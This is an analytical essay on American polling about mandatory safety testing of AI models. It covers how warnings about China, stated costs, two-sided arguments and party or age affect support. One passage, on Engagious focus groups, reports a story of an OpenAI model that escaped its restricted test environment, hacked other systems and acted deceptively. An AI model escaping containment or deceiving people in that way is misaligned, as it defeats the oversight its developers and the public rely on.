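The nationalist article did little to change either answer. Only the arms race article had a clear effect, lowering agreement with more military investment by "27%", according to GovAI. This probably doesn't mean 27 percentage points, because people answered on a scale of agreement. GovAI's *Additional data analysis results* shows that the articles didn't make people more or less likely to answer "I don't know", so the null results don't come from confused readers dropping out of one group.

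The two experiments were very different, so the apparent contradiction with the Gingrich poll may not be real. Zhang and Dafoe's control group had already read about a race with China, so the nationalist article added only a call to win it. Testing how mentions of China affect opinion would require a control group that reads nothing about China. Each group also had only about 500 people. On a yes-or-no question, groups of that size have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 9 points, and an experiment can easily miss a smaller one. Zhang and Dafoe also asked about weapons and cooperation, not about testing commercial models, and they ran their survey four years before ChatGPT.

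Their respondents didn't see competition and cooperation as opposites. On average they weakly agreed with both the statement about military investment and the one about cooperation, and their two answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). People who had read the arms race article were somewhat more likely to treat the two as alternatives, but the correlation was still only −0.12.

Researchers do not appear to have published a newer randomized test of whether warning people about China reduces their support for AI safety rules. Lundgren and Tallberg's December 2025 experiment covered both countries, but none of its hypothetical proposals involved losing ground to a rival.

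### China as a reason for testing

Supporters of testing can also cite the threat from China. While opponents worry that China will build a powerful model first, supporters can point to the danger that Chinese agents or terrorists will use an American model released too early. To address this danger, testers try to make the model help with, say, a cyberattack before it is released. If they succeed, the company adds safeguards before people abroad can use it.

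Republicans respond well to this argument, or at least to survey questions that contain it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) gives the full questions from the group's May survey of 750 Republican voters. Of those voters, 83% were very or somewhat concerned that foreign adversaries, terrorists or criminals could exploit advanced AI to harm Americans. Respondents were next told that President Trump was considering a plan to test advanced systems "for national security risks" before release, and 77% supported it.

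The survey doesn't show how much the security argument added, because every respondent got the same version and Trump's name alone would attract many Republican voters.

The AI Policy Institute's June 2024 poll shows how much support for caution can rise when a question presents it as protection against foreign threats. According to TIME, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible "to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI". In the question, the careful approach meant preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so people could choose it because they feared China. In the other poll from that summer, which asked people to choose between preventing harm and beating China, 48% supported caution.

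In both June 2024 and January 2025, 63% of voters told the institute that exporting powerful models to potential adversaries such as China should be illegal. Supporters of an export ban presumably think that American models can be dangerous when a rival uses them, which is also a reason to test them.

The security case for testing has limits. Testing a model's behavior doesn't stop a spy from stealing the model and removing its safeguards. It also does nothing about models that China builds on its own. If Chinese models are nearly as good as American ones, an adversary who can't misuse the American model will use the Chinese one a few months later. So the security case is strongest while America is well ahead, which is also when a delay is least likely to make it lose the lead.

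Worry about China can make people want an American authority over AI rather than none. Sargent and colleagues asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. Each extra point on the scale of concern about a Chinese lead was associated with about 14% higher odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above", after adjusting for age, income and other views. The estimated association with choosing "no oversight necessary" was zero. Few people seem to have chosen that answer, so the estimate is imprecise, but it gives no sign that fear of China makes people want to leave AI unsupervised.

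### An agreement that binds China

If China adopted the same testing requirements, the two delays in the formula for the lead would cancel out, and a six-month lead would stay at six months. A voter who opposed testing only because of China would then have no reason to oppose it. Respondents to a survey question that offers such an agreement can therefore support safety without giving up the race with China.

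Most people don't believe China would comply with an agreement limiting AI. In the Gingrich poll, 74% had no trust in the Chinese Communist Party to keep such an agreement, 14% had some trust and 4% had a great deal. To a voter who expects cheating, a treaty would make things worse, because America would slow down while China only pretended to.

The May survey for Americans for Responsible Innovation nevertheless found that 77% of Republican voters would support Trump negotiating an agreement with China, while 9% would oppose it. But the question was very leading. Respondents were told that Trump could "force them to agree to American rules", keep terrorists from using AI to build biological weapons, and ensure that America set the global standard. They weren't told that America might have to accept restrictions too, or that China might cheat.

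American opinion is much more divided when respondents aren't told that the United States would beat China. Fox News (2026) found in May that 51% of voters wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, American respondents showed no clear preference between international and national rules, whereas Chinese respondents preferred national ones.

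Inspections might reassure people who distrust China. Sargent and colleagues describe proposals for an international body, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would inspect the sites where companies train AI models. A pollster could randomly assign people to one of three versions of a testing law: one that applied only to American companies, one that China promised to match, and one with inspections in both countries. If the promise did not raise support but inspections did, distrust would be the main obstacle. If neither raised support, people might dislike having foreign inspectors in American laboratories, or might not have worried much about China to begin with.

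### How vague is "falling behind"?

Opponents of regulation can reasonably complain that questions like Change Research's are vague about the consequences of "ceding the lead." It could mean that a Chinese company sells more chatbots, or that the Chinese military can shut down American power stations. People who think of chatbots will readily give up the lead, but their answers won't predict how they would vote after a campaign warning of attacks on power stations.

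Some evidence supports this complaint. A specific loss of life frightens people more than a lower ranking does. The Gingrich poll linked a Chinese lead to the "safety of the American people", and preferences moved a lot. In 2003, mentioning thousands of casualties appears to have reduced support for a war in Iraq by 25 points.

One reply is that "falling behind China" isn't vague to everyone, because many people already imagine something frightening when they are asked about it. When RAND asked about China becoming the world leader in AI, without mentioning armies or power stations, 38% gave the highest possible rating of concern. The nationalist article in the 2018 experiment described the stakes more explicitly but had little effect, although its readers had already heard about an arms race.

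Supporters of testing can also point out that their side of the question is just as vague. "Safe and well-regulated" doesn't mention an engineered epidemic, just as "ceding the lead" doesn't mention a blackout. If a pollster describes the Chinese threat vividly but leaves the danger of untested models abstract, the result will show that people respond more to vivid dangers than to abstract ones, as they do on most subjects. Pollsters should describe both dangers in equally concrete terms.

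A poll question about losing ground to China has to describe a loss that testing could plausibly cause. A 30-day review might let a Chinese company release a comparable model a month before an American one. It is much harder to explain how the same delay would give China control of the power grid. Opponents who believe testing would give China a lasting advantage need to say how long the tests would take and why American companies couldn't catch up afterwards. A pollster could include that explanation in the question so that voters could judge it along with the conclusion.

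## Hearing critics and supporters before answering

Some pollsters present a drawback of testing as an opposing argument, usually alongside what supporters say, and let respondents judge. The AI Policy Institute words many of its questions this way. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation has people read ten arguments before they answer. Such questions are closer to a real political debate than questions that state a tradeoff, but they show less about what people would give up for safety.

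### A cost that people may doubt

An opposing argument will usually remove less support than a stated tradeoff with the same cost. Imagine a voter who values a testing law at 10 points on some private scale and would count a six-month delay as a loss of 15. If a pollster tells her that the delay will happen, she opposes the law. If critics only predict the delay, and she gives them an even chance of being right, her expected loss is

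0.5 × 15 = 7.5 points

and she supports the law, although she wouldn't accept a delay that she knew was coming.

In three of the institute's questions about testing or review, critics warn about government power as well as slower progress. Many Americans would dislike government control of AI even if testing were free and instant. If support falls after people read both objections, nobody can tell which one caused the drop. The supporters' sentence may also win back some of the people the critics put off, which makes the effect of the objections even harder to measure.

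### How competing arguments cancel out

Political scientists use the word *frame* for an argument that draws attention to one side of an issue. In much of the early research, each person saw only one frame, and the effects were large. In 2004 Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault objected that voters in a democracy normally hear both sides. One of their experiments asked people whether a group with extreme views should be free to hold a rally. Some people heard about free speech, some about the risk of violence, and some about both. People who heard one argument moved toward that side, but those who heard both took positions that better fit their general values.

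Dennis Chong and James Druckman added in 2007 that the result depends on how strong the arguments are. They studied a proposal to limit urban growth, using arguments that other people had rated for strength. One strong argument for the limits was that they would preserve open space, and one against was that they would make housing more expensive. An argument's strength mattered more than how often it was repeated. Strong arguments on opposite sides roughly canceled out, while a strong argument outweighed a weak one. A weak argument sometimes pushed people away from the side it supported.

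In the invented figures below, competing arguments about an AI testing mandate cancel out almost completely.

| What people read before answering | Support |
|---|---|
| The policy only | 75% |
| The policy and the critics' argument | 63% |
| The policy and the supporters' argument | 83% |
| The policy and both arguments | 74% |

The critics' argument lowers support by 12 points when nobody answers it. A pollster who ran only the last version, the two-sided question, might report that criticism hardly affects support. That question is useful for estimating how many people would support the policy after an evenly matched debate, but it can't show how much support would fall if an objection went unanswered.

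### Ten arguments about testing

The Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults from July 30 to August 7, 2025. Its report, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), includes the full questionnaire, which took about 20 minutes. Respondents first read a briefing on what AI is and what it might bring, including life-saving drugs, earlier detection of tumors and several trillion dollars of economic growth. They then read about flawed and biased decisions, fake videos, and some experts' fear that highly autonomous programs could escape human control. They also read that other experts consider such fears exaggerated.

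Next, the Program described two approaches to regulation. The government can act after a product has harmed someone, or it can try to prevent the harm, as it does by requiring tests of new drugs. The proposal took the preventive approach to any new AI program that would make decisions with significant effects on people, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical coverage. The government, or an outside body it had verified, would test whether the program followed regulations and best practices, protected data and avoided unintended bias. A program that failed would not go into general use.

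This testing mandate has real force because it lets the government keep a program off the market. But it covers decision-making software, which may be quite simple, rather than the most powerful models. The tests check for unfair or unlawful decisions, not for help with biological weapons. People can picture a wrongly refused loan more easily than an engineered epidemic, so support for testing powerful models could be higher or lower.

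Respondents then read five arguments for the proposal and five against, in alternating order, and rated how convincing each one was. Experts from both sides of the debate had reviewed the material, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025).

| Argument for testing | Convincing (very) | Argument against testing | Convincing (very) |
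|---|---|---|---|
| Government should prevent mass harm, as it does with drugs | 83% (39%) | Excessive caution hurts innovation and raises prices | 60% (20%) |
| Companies cut corners, so caution is worth some lost innovation | 84% (40%) | Industry can address risks faster than government | 64% (22%) |
| A fraud-detection program wrongly accused thousands of people | 84% (47%) | The law already makes companies liable for harm | 62% (20%) |
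| Health insurers used AI to reject valid claims | 82% (45%) | Companies that harm customers lose them | 59% (19%) |
| Many programs treat some groups worse | 77% (33%) | Officials would put their own bias into the tests | 69% (25%) |

Finally, the Program repeated the proposal and asked respondents for a decision. Overall, 79% favored it and 20% opposed it. They also rated it from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable". Of all respondents, 15% rated it below 5, 15% rated it exactly 5, and 70% rated it higher.

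### Convinced by the critics but still in favor

The innovation argument combines two of the drawbacks that opponents predict. Respondents read that trying to anticipate every harm would slow development, and that AI businesses would pass the extra expense on to consumers. They also read that "being so cautious will hurt innovation" and that people could lose many of AI's benefits. Sixty percent found the argument convincing.

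The Program didn't publish how people who found the innovation argument convincing answered the final question, but the totals give a minimum. Since 60% of adults found the argument convincing and 79% favored the tests, at least 60 + 79 − 100 = 39% did both. So at least about two-thirds of the people who found the argument convincing still wanted the tests. Of the critics' five arguments, the most adults (69%) found the one about biased officials convincing, so at least 69 + 79 − 100 = 48% found it convincing and still favored the tests.

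These people didn't dismiss the critics, so disbelief can't fully explain their support. But that doesn't show that they all agreed to pay higher prices for safety, because respondents seem to have called arguments "convincing" without necessarily thinking they were correct. The supporters' argument that caution is better "even if it means slowing down some innovation" was convincing to 84%. At least 44% must therefore have found both this argument and the innovation argument against testing convincing. Many respondents were probably just granting that each side had a point.

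Only 20% of respondents found the innovation argument *very* convincing, the same share that opposed the tests. If these were largely the same people, the argument may have persuaded nearly everyone who took it seriously, or people who already disliked regulation may have rated it highly. A published breakdown would help show how much the two groups overlapped, but not whether people opposed the tests before they found the argument convincing.

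How convincing respondents found the critics' arguments did not predict their final support well. In the same survey, respondents also considered a law requiring labels on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio and videos. Between 53% and 57% found the arguments against that law convincing, compared with 59% to 69% for the arguments against testing. Yet support was almost the same, at 80% for labels and 79% for tests.

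The critics' five arguments included slower innovation, higher prices and mistrust of officials, but none mentioned China. The survey therefore did not test support against concerns about competition with China, the objection that American politicians raise most insistently.

### The same test without the arguments

In February 2026 the Program for Public Consultation asked about a very similar requirement without the long briefing or any arguments. It told respondents that the tests were to ensure that decision-making programs follow regulations, protect data and avoid unintended bias, and asked about a proposal that new programs "first pass a government-designed test". The Program reported that 78% of Americans were in favor and 22% were opposed, based on about 2,000 responses. In Ohio, where 600 adults answered the same question in May and June, 76% were in favor and 23% were opposed.

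Support was 78% without the arguments and 79% with them. Each national survey has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the margin for the difference is about 4. If the two surveys were otherwise comparable, the briefing and the ten arguments could plausibly have lowered support by as much as 3 points or raised it by as much as 5, but they are very unlikely to have caused a large drop.

The two surveys weren't entirely comparable because they took place six months apart and the longer version let an independent body run the tests, which may appeal to people who distrust the government. The timing is probably the smaller problem. In March 2024, 81% had favored the tests after a similar exercise, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Opinion had hardly changed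 in more than a year, even though the White House had just published a plan that opposed AI regulation. In 2024, the Program for Public Consultation also reported that majorities found the argument that regulation would stifle innovation convincing.

The Program for Public Consultation explains that for its 2026 questions it chose policies that had already won majorities in both parties after briefings and arguments. Any policy whose support had collapsed in the longer exercise would have been left out of the comparison, so the match between 78% and 79% can't show that popular policies generally keep their support after a debate.

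Steven Kull, the Program's director, concluded that the public is "wary of government regulation" but more wary of unconstrained AI. The figures fit his conclusion quite well, since most people gave some credit to every argument against testing and most of them still wanted the tests.

### One sentence from each side

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters asked about the most advanced models, so it is closer to the subject of most current bills. It gave people much less to read. In three questions about testing or review, they read a description of the policy and one sentence each from supporters and critics, then said whether they were in favor. The table shortens the published wording.

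| Policy | Supporters say | Critics say | Support | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bill requiring companies to test the most powerful systems before release | It would prevent large-scale harm and stop adversaries from exploiting unsafe American technology | It would slow innovation and give government too much control | 71% | 13% | 16% |
| A formal federal review of advanced models before release | Powerful AI needs checks, like other products that could affect public safety | It could create red tape, slow innovation and give officials too much control | 65% | 19% | 15% |
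| Tests of advanced models by government experts for national security risks | Government could catch serious risks before wide release | It could give government too much influence and slow American AI development | 59% | 23% | 18% |

A bill requiring companies to test their models had 12 points more support than testing by government experts. Critics warned about slower development and government power in both cases, so the presence of those warnings alone can't explain the gap. It more likely comes from who would run the tests. Someone who wants companies to test their models but doesn't trust federal officials to do it would support the bill and oppose the government program.

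The question with 59% support also didn't ask about a mandate. It described the government as "working with major AI companies" to let its experts test models, and asked about "government safety testing" in general. So neither opponents nor supporters of regulation can use the 59% as the true level of support for mandatory testing, or as proof that support for a mandate would survive the criticism.

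The institute asked respondents whether government review should be required or voluntary, without presenting arguments from either side. Required review was the choice of 65%, and 22% chose voluntary review. Respondents could oppose making the tests mandatory and still want the government to run them, so the 22% includes some people who support testing.

Critics mentioned China directly in another survey question, about working with other countries on shared safety standards. They said this could slow American progress while adversaries "like China" continued without restrictions. Support was 55%, lower than for any of the three testing policies, and 26% were opposed. The warning about China may have contributed to the lower support, but critics also warned of foreign influence over American companies, which a domestic testing law wouldn't involve.

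### Why 59% to 78% is not erosion

In its report on the survey, the AI Policy Institute groups eight questions together and concludes that support for oversight "persists across question framings". Support ranges from 59% to 78%, but the questions describe different policies, so the lower figures don't show that support eroded.

The two ends of the range also come from different kinds of questions. The 59% figure measures support for a single policy, while the 78% is the share who preferred mandatory safeguards to no regulation of AI developers. A more moderate alternative would probably have attracted more people, whatever they thought of the safeguards.

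The institute's own questions about data centers show how much the alternative can matter. When the choice was between banning new data centers locally and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. When the other option was to allow them with safeguards, 38% chose the identically worded ban. Neither critics nor costs explain the 19-point difference. Many people preferred a ban to data centers without AI-specific rules, but liked data centers with safeguards even more.

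Apparently every respondent answered all eight questions about oversight, although the institute mentions "split-sample experiments" in its description of its methods and refers to the section about these questions. The published results give smaller group sizes only for two questions about voting and party, which the institute put to only some respondents. Even if the institute did divide the sample for the eight questions, the policies would still differ.

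These eight results also aren't independent confirmations that the public wants oversight. A person who supported government testing in an early question might support a formal review in the next one partly to be consistent. If the institute used the published order, people had also answered questions about losing control of AI and a guaranteed "off switch" before they were asked about the bill that 71% supported.

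The institute, which favors regulation, wrote both sides' arguments. It says it generally paired options with their "strongest objection", but a warning that a bill would "slow innovation" is hardly the strongest case an opponent could make. It omits how long the delay would be and which products people would have to wait for. The institute also points to a 2023 study in which YouGov asked some of its questions again and got similar answers. That is evidence that the institute's samples are sound, but both pollsters would also get similar answers if a question were slanted.

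### Whether the AI results fit the theory

If competing arguments cancel out, support should be similar whether or not a question includes them, as it was in the Maryland surveys. The institute didn't ask about the bill without the arguments, so the only comparison is with other polls. Among respondents who took a side, about 85% supported the bill (71 ÷ (71 + 13)). The Massachusetts proposal to make companies assess catastrophic risks also had 85% support among people with an opinion, and that question didn't include critics' arguments. The exact match is partly luck, because different voters judged different policies, but there is no sign that hearing both sides greatly reduced support.

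The results fit less well with the idea that equally strong arguments cancel out. People in the Maryland survey found the case for testing clearly more convincing than the case against, so support should have grown. Perhaps it couldn't grow much, because nearly eight in ten already favored testing and the rest included people who object to regulation on principle. The supporters' arguments may also have been familiar. Most people can already think of reasons to test a dangerous product, so reading them adds little.

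One-sided questions seem to produce lower support. In the Gingrich poll, support for limits on AI development fell 16 points after questions that warned only about China. In California, by contrast, 62% supported SB 1047 in the jointly written poll that presented both sides. The comparison is loose, but it is consistent with the framing experiments, in which an objection reduced support more when people didn't hear a reply.

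Sniderman and Theriault's main claim is that hearing both sides helps people answer in line with their own values, and it has not been tested for AI. To test it, a researcher would have to measure people's attitudes toward government and technology, then check whether those attitudes predict support for mandatory testing better among people who read both arguments than among people who read one. Overall support could stay at 79% in every group even if the claim were true.

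### How the technology-optimist script fared

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes another way to find out which arguments work. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a message, so researchers can see how they react to each sentence. Engagious, a research firm, ran these tests in focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It held one round on July 28 and 29, 2026, and another on August 13 and 20.

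Participants heard a script in favor of safety rules. It began with present problems, such as harm to children and lost jobs, then moved on to catastrophic risks and finally to specific policies, including government testing of AI systems for risks. In July the script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In August, Engagious replaced these warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its restricted test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of this incident, and Engagious reports that it made catastrophic risks much more believable.

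The firm also tested a "techno-optimistic" script for the opposing side, but the script did poorly. Participants doubted its promises of rapid gains in health, longevity, food production and the economy. They also doubted that AI would solve the problem of its own energy use or be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children.

This weakens the argument that testing would delay medical breakthroughs, because people who don't expect AI to produce a cure have no reason to mind waiting for it. Opponents of testing might do better with modest claims. The Maryland briefing mentioned earlier detection of tumors and new drugs without promising miracles, and 60% of respondents then found it convincing that too much caution could deprive people of AI's benefits. This evidence is only suggestive, because reading an argument in a survey is very different from hearing a script in a focus group.

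Engagious didn't publish the number of participants or their dial scores, so nobody can judge how large the differences were. Focus groups are usually small and don't represent the public. The firm was looking for a persuasive case for safety rules, and a technology company's own campaign staff might have written a better opposing script. Judging by Engagious' summary, that script also promoted the benefits of AI instead of arguing against testing. The tests are better evidence that voters disbelieve extravagant promises than that they would dismiss a well-made warning about delay, cost or China. Some of the conservative men worried that nothing would restrain China if America regulated itself, though most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

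### What months of campaigning could do

A two-sided survey question presents each side's argument once, usually at about the same length, and the respondent answers a moment later. In a campaign against a testing bill, opponents might spend ten times as much as supporters, and many voters might hear only the opponents. The relevant figure would then be support among people who have heard only the objections, which two-sided questions don't measure.

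The order of the arguments also matters more when they are spread over several months. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) summarize research in which the effects of an argument usually fade, so the side people hear last has an advantage. When people read both arguments within a minute, neither has much time to fade. If critics advertised in the final week before a vote, the case supporters made months earlier might have little effect.

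However, Druckman and colleagues found the opposite in their own experiment on health care policy when people could choose what to read. Those people kept the opinion they had formed from the first argument and rejected later arguments. Hearing the first argument several times had a similar effect. Voters who take little interest in AI may be open to a late advertisement, while those who follow the subject may have settled their views long before it appears. The side that reaches interested voters first could therefore benefit more from repetition than a side that starts late.

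A campaign can also make a vague cost believable. The institute's critics had one sentence to say that testing would slow innovation. Advertisers could spend months showing a patient who is waiting for a treatment, naming the drug, and recruiting doctors to say that the bill would delay it. A voter who gave the critics an even chance of being right might become almost certain they were right, and would then respond to their argument as if the tradeoff had been stated as fact. Supporters could do the same with a real accident, as Engagious did with the escaped model. But voters, unlike survey respondents, can skip the advertisements, so a campaign might move fewer people than a pollster's single sentence.

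Researchers could study this by recruiting several thousand people and randomly assigning each to receive the critics' message, the supporters' message, both, or an unrelated message every week for two months. They would ask participants about the testing bill at the end of the two months and again a month later. Another group could receive the supporters' message for the first month and the critics' for the second, to see whether later criticism undoes any support gained earlier.

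## Which groups change their answer

A campaign against a testing bill would want to know which voters its arguments persuade, and these may not be the voters who support the bill least. In a hypothetical survey, 85% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans support a testing mandate when the question mentions no drawbacks. When the question mentions a six-month delay, support is 70% among Democrats and 62% among Republicans. Republicans support the mandate less in both versions, but mentioning the delay lowers support by 15 points among Democrats and only 3 points among Republicans.

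In nearly all published breakdowns by party, age or attitude, the pollsters asked everyone the same version of the question. These breakdowns show what share of each group favors caution, but not which groups would change their answer if the question mentioned a drawback of testing. Measuring that change requires comparing each group's answers to versions with and without the drawback.

Results for subgroups are also less precise than results for the full sample. The September 2026 poll by the AP-NORC Center (2026) has a margin of error of 2.9 points for all 2,140 adults, but 4.3 for Democrats, 4.7 for Republicans and 6.6 for independents. A gap of less than about 6 points between Democrats and Republicans could easily be due to chance. Most AI polls are smaller, so their margins are usually wider.

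### Who moved after a warning about China

The closest thing to evidence that support erodes in particular groups comes from America's New Majority Project, which asked voters about limits on AI development before and after two questions about China.

| Group | Wanted limits before | Wanted limits after | Change | Saw a Chinese lead as the greater risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 66% | 50% | −16 | 47% |
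| Democrats | 64% | 50% | −14 | 37% |
| Independents | 67% | 51% | −16 | 45% |
| Women | 70% | 51% | −19 | 42% |
| Men | 61% | 49% | −12 | 44% |
| Baby boomers and older | 73% | 52% | −21 | 49% |
| Generation X | 65% | 46% | −19 | 44% |
| Millennials | 60% | 50% | −10 | 41% |
| Generation Z | 55% | 53% | −2 | 23% |

The warning about China reduced support for testing almost equally among Republicans and Democrats, even though Republicans were more likely to call a Chinese lead the greater risk. The two drops differed by 2 points. With about 740 Republicans and 720 Democrats in the sample, that difference has a margin of error of up to 7 points.

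The project's own political categories, which it bases on voters' agreement with a set of statements, approval of the president and party preference, differ a little more. Support for limits fell by 17 points among the "New Majority" and by 11 among the "Left Minority". The project doesn't give the size of either group.

Age made a much bigger difference. Before the warning, support for limits was highest among the oldest voters and lowest among Generation Z, then aged about 18 to 27. Support then fell 19 points more among the oldest voters, which left the two groups almost level. The sample's published make-up suggests that it included about 250 members of Generation Z and 700 boomers or older. If so, the 19-point difference has a margin of error of about 10 points, and chance alone probably doesn't explain it.

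Generation Z may have held steady because many of its members didn't share the worry behind the warning. Forty-nine percent had at least some trust in the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI, compared with 6% of boomers and older voters. Someone who expects China to keep its word has less reason to give up limits at home. But 49% is surprisingly high, and some young respondents may have been clicking at random. Random clicking produces much the same mix of answers both times, so it can make a group's opinions look firm.

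Women's support fell by 7 points more than men's, just outside a margin of error of about 6. With this many groups to compare, one or two gaps of that size could easily appear by chance. The lack of a control group is another reason for caution.

### Republicans and Democrats on questions that name a cost

In a Gallup survey reported by Vigers and Lall, 88% of Democrats, 79% of Republicans and 79% of independents chose rules for AI even if it developed more slowly. These figures don't measure how the prospect of a slowdown changed support, so the 9-point gap between Democrats and Republicans doesn't show that the slowdown reduced Republican support.

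Democrats may want more regulation to begin with. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July that asked, without mentioning any cost, whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Among Democrats, 80% answered "too little", compared with 58% of Republicans, a 22-point gap with a margin of error of about 7 points. The gap is narrower on Gallup's question, which mentions a slowdown, but this does not show that a slowdown lowers support more among Democrats than among Republicans, because the two questions are about different things and were asked a year apart.

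Change Research's two surveys also measured levels of support by party. In March 2025, Swartz reports, majorities in every party preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive. In April 2026, when the question mentioned possibly ceding the lead to China, Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats or independents were, but more Republicans still wanted regulation than opposed it. That doesn't establish a majority, and the difference from 2025 might reflect some erosion among Republicans, the different wording or a year of news.

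In Pew Research Center (2026), 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats considered it at least very important for the United States to lead in AI. When a survey question makes people choose between safety and beating China, choosing safety is therefore a bigger sacrifice for the average Republican.

Politico asked people who voted for Trump in 2024 whether they preferred safe and well-regulated AI, even if China developed faster, or developing AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. Those who identify with his MAGA movement were evenly split, with 42% choosing each option. Among Trump's other voters, 54% chose safety, so support for safety was 12 points higher in that group. The article doesn't give the size of either group.

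Trump voters in the same poll were more likely to want some government role in regulating AI than to choose safety over beating China. Only 13% wanted the government to stay out, while about three in four wanted either strict regulation or broad principles for companies to work out. At most 54% of either group of Trump voters chose safety over beating China. So at least about a fifth of all Trump voters wanted the government to play some role but didn't choose safety over beating China. They may not have changed their minds, since wanting broad principles is consistent with wanting fast development. But they are the people a campaign about China could most easily reach.

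Republicans are much more willing to accept a delay when a danger has been found. In the May 2026 poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), 81% of Republican voters said the government should be able to delay a model's release if national security experts found that it posed a serious cyber or biological threat, and 8% disagreed. In this question, the delay is the policy itself rather than a side effect. These voters weren't asked about a routine 30-day wait for every model, including harmless ones, which is harder to defend.

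Republicans and Democrats also agreed in the survey in which the Program for Public Consultation had people read ten arguments. Afterwards, 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats favored government tests of decision-making programs, a gap too small to mean much in a sample of 1,202. Support differed more by where people lived, with 74% in favor in very red states and 85% in very blue ones. These figures measure support only after everyone had read the same arguments, so they can't show whether the critics' case moved one party more than the other.

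### Why the party order reverses

Republicans are more likely than Democrats to support some kinds of testing and less likely to support others. AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) breaks down the answers of 339 Republicans and 362 Democrats in its June survey. These figures show how much each party supports testing, not how that support changes when cost, speed or competition with China is raised.

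| Question | Form | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests by government experts for national security risks | Support or oppose | 65% | 56% |
| A formal review before release | Support or oppose | 66% | 64% |
| A bill requiring companies to test | Support or oppose | 72% | 72% |
| Required rather than voluntary review | Forced choice | 62% | 70% |
| A review like that for new drugs rather than light-touch oversight | Forced choice | 64% | 76% |
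| More safety review rather than helping companies develop AI quickly | Forced choice | 62% | 74% |

The obvious explanation is the reason given for testing. Support was 9 points higher among Republicans when the tests were for national security risks, and 8 points higher among Democrats when the question offered a choice between required and voluntary review without giving a reason. Opinion on related policies follows a similar pattern. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to favor limiting exports of AI technology to adversaries (72% to 61%). Democrats were more likely to favor shared safety standards with other countries (55% to 49%), in a question that included critics' warning that China would carry on without restrictions.

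Either lead alone could be due to chance. The institute reports a margin of error of 4.2 points for its whole sample, about a third larger than for a simple random sample of that size. Widening the margin for a gap between the parties by the same proportion brings it to almost 10 points. The total swing of 17 points between the two questions is harder to attribute to chance, since even a cautious margin for it is about 14 points. But the Republican lead on national security testing nearly disappears when the institute groups people by their 2024 vote: 61% of Trump voters and 60% of Harris voters support it.

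The table also gives a reason to doubt that national security made the difference. Democrats still led by 12 points on the last question, which described a review for cyberattacks, biological weapons and nuclear attacks and included the statement that some officials saw "serious national security risks". Democrats led on all three forced choices and on none of the support-or-oppose questions.

The alternatives that pollsters offer may explain this better. A Republican who doesn't object to testing might still prefer voluntary review, light-touch oversight or faster development when given the choice. About 23% or 24% of Republicans chose these options, compared with 15% to 19% of Democrats. Most Republicans supported the tests on the support-or-oppose questions, which offered no such alternatives.

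Democrats may have been reacting to who would run the tests. The national security question began by saying that the federal government "has been working with major AI companies", and in June 2026 that meant the Trump administration. Among Democrats, 28% opposed the tests, compared with 18% of Republicans. A pollster could separate these explanations by telling a random half of each party that the required test is for national security, and the other half that the same test is for a purpose such as protecting consumers.

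### Conflicting evidence on age

In the same survey, young voters appeared to be the weakest supporters of testing. Among those aged 18 to 34, 50% chose required review, 28% chose voluntary review and 22% weren't sure. Support for required review rose with age to 74% among voters 65 and older. The bill to make companies test their models was supported by 46% of the youngest group and 83% of the oldest. The youngest group had 215 people, so its margin of error is about 9 points, far too small to explain these gaps.

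Other surveys contradict this pattern. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, voters under 30 were more likely than those 65 and older to favor careful AI development over rapid progress to stay ahead of China. In Annenberg's survey, 74% of adults under 30 and 70% of those 65 and older said the government had done too little to regulate AI, a difference well within the margin of error.

Survey results conflict on which generation worries more about AI. The AI Policy Institute reports that 41% of the youngest voters it surveyed and 73% of the oldest were more concerned than excited about AI. When Annenberg asked whether AI's impact on the country over the next ten years would be positive or negative, 47% of adults under 30 expected a negative impact, compared with 30% of those 65 and older.

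Some of the disagreement may come from how each pollster recruited its respondents. Annenberg used a panel recruited by random sampling. The institute bought its sample from online panels that people choose to join, some for small rewards, and careless answers are a known problem in such panels. If young members answered more carelessly, they would appear to care less about safety than they do. The institute gives less weight to people who fail its attention checks, which should reduce the problem but may not remove it.

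Young adults may also want a different kind of regulation. In Annenberg's survey, 69% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on jobs, compared with 50% of those 65 and older. Someone mainly worried about finding work can think the government has done too little about AI and still have no strong view on testing whether models can help people make biological weapons. Such a voter might ignore a warning about delay but take one about lost jobs seriously.

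### Following party leaders

One theory is that groups respond differently because voters take cues from politicians they trust. Republicans who have never thought about a technical subject like AI testing can adopt Trump's position instead of working out their own. If this theory is right, a warning about China should change more Republicans' answers when it comes from Trump than when it comes from unnamed critics.

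Politico's results fit this theory, since Trump's most devoted voters were the least inclined to put safety ahead of beating China. But many Republicans don't seem to know where Trump stands. *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, asked whether the president prioritized innovation or safety in AI. Among Republicans, 42% said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% weren't sure. Asked for their own priority, 73% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats chose safety.

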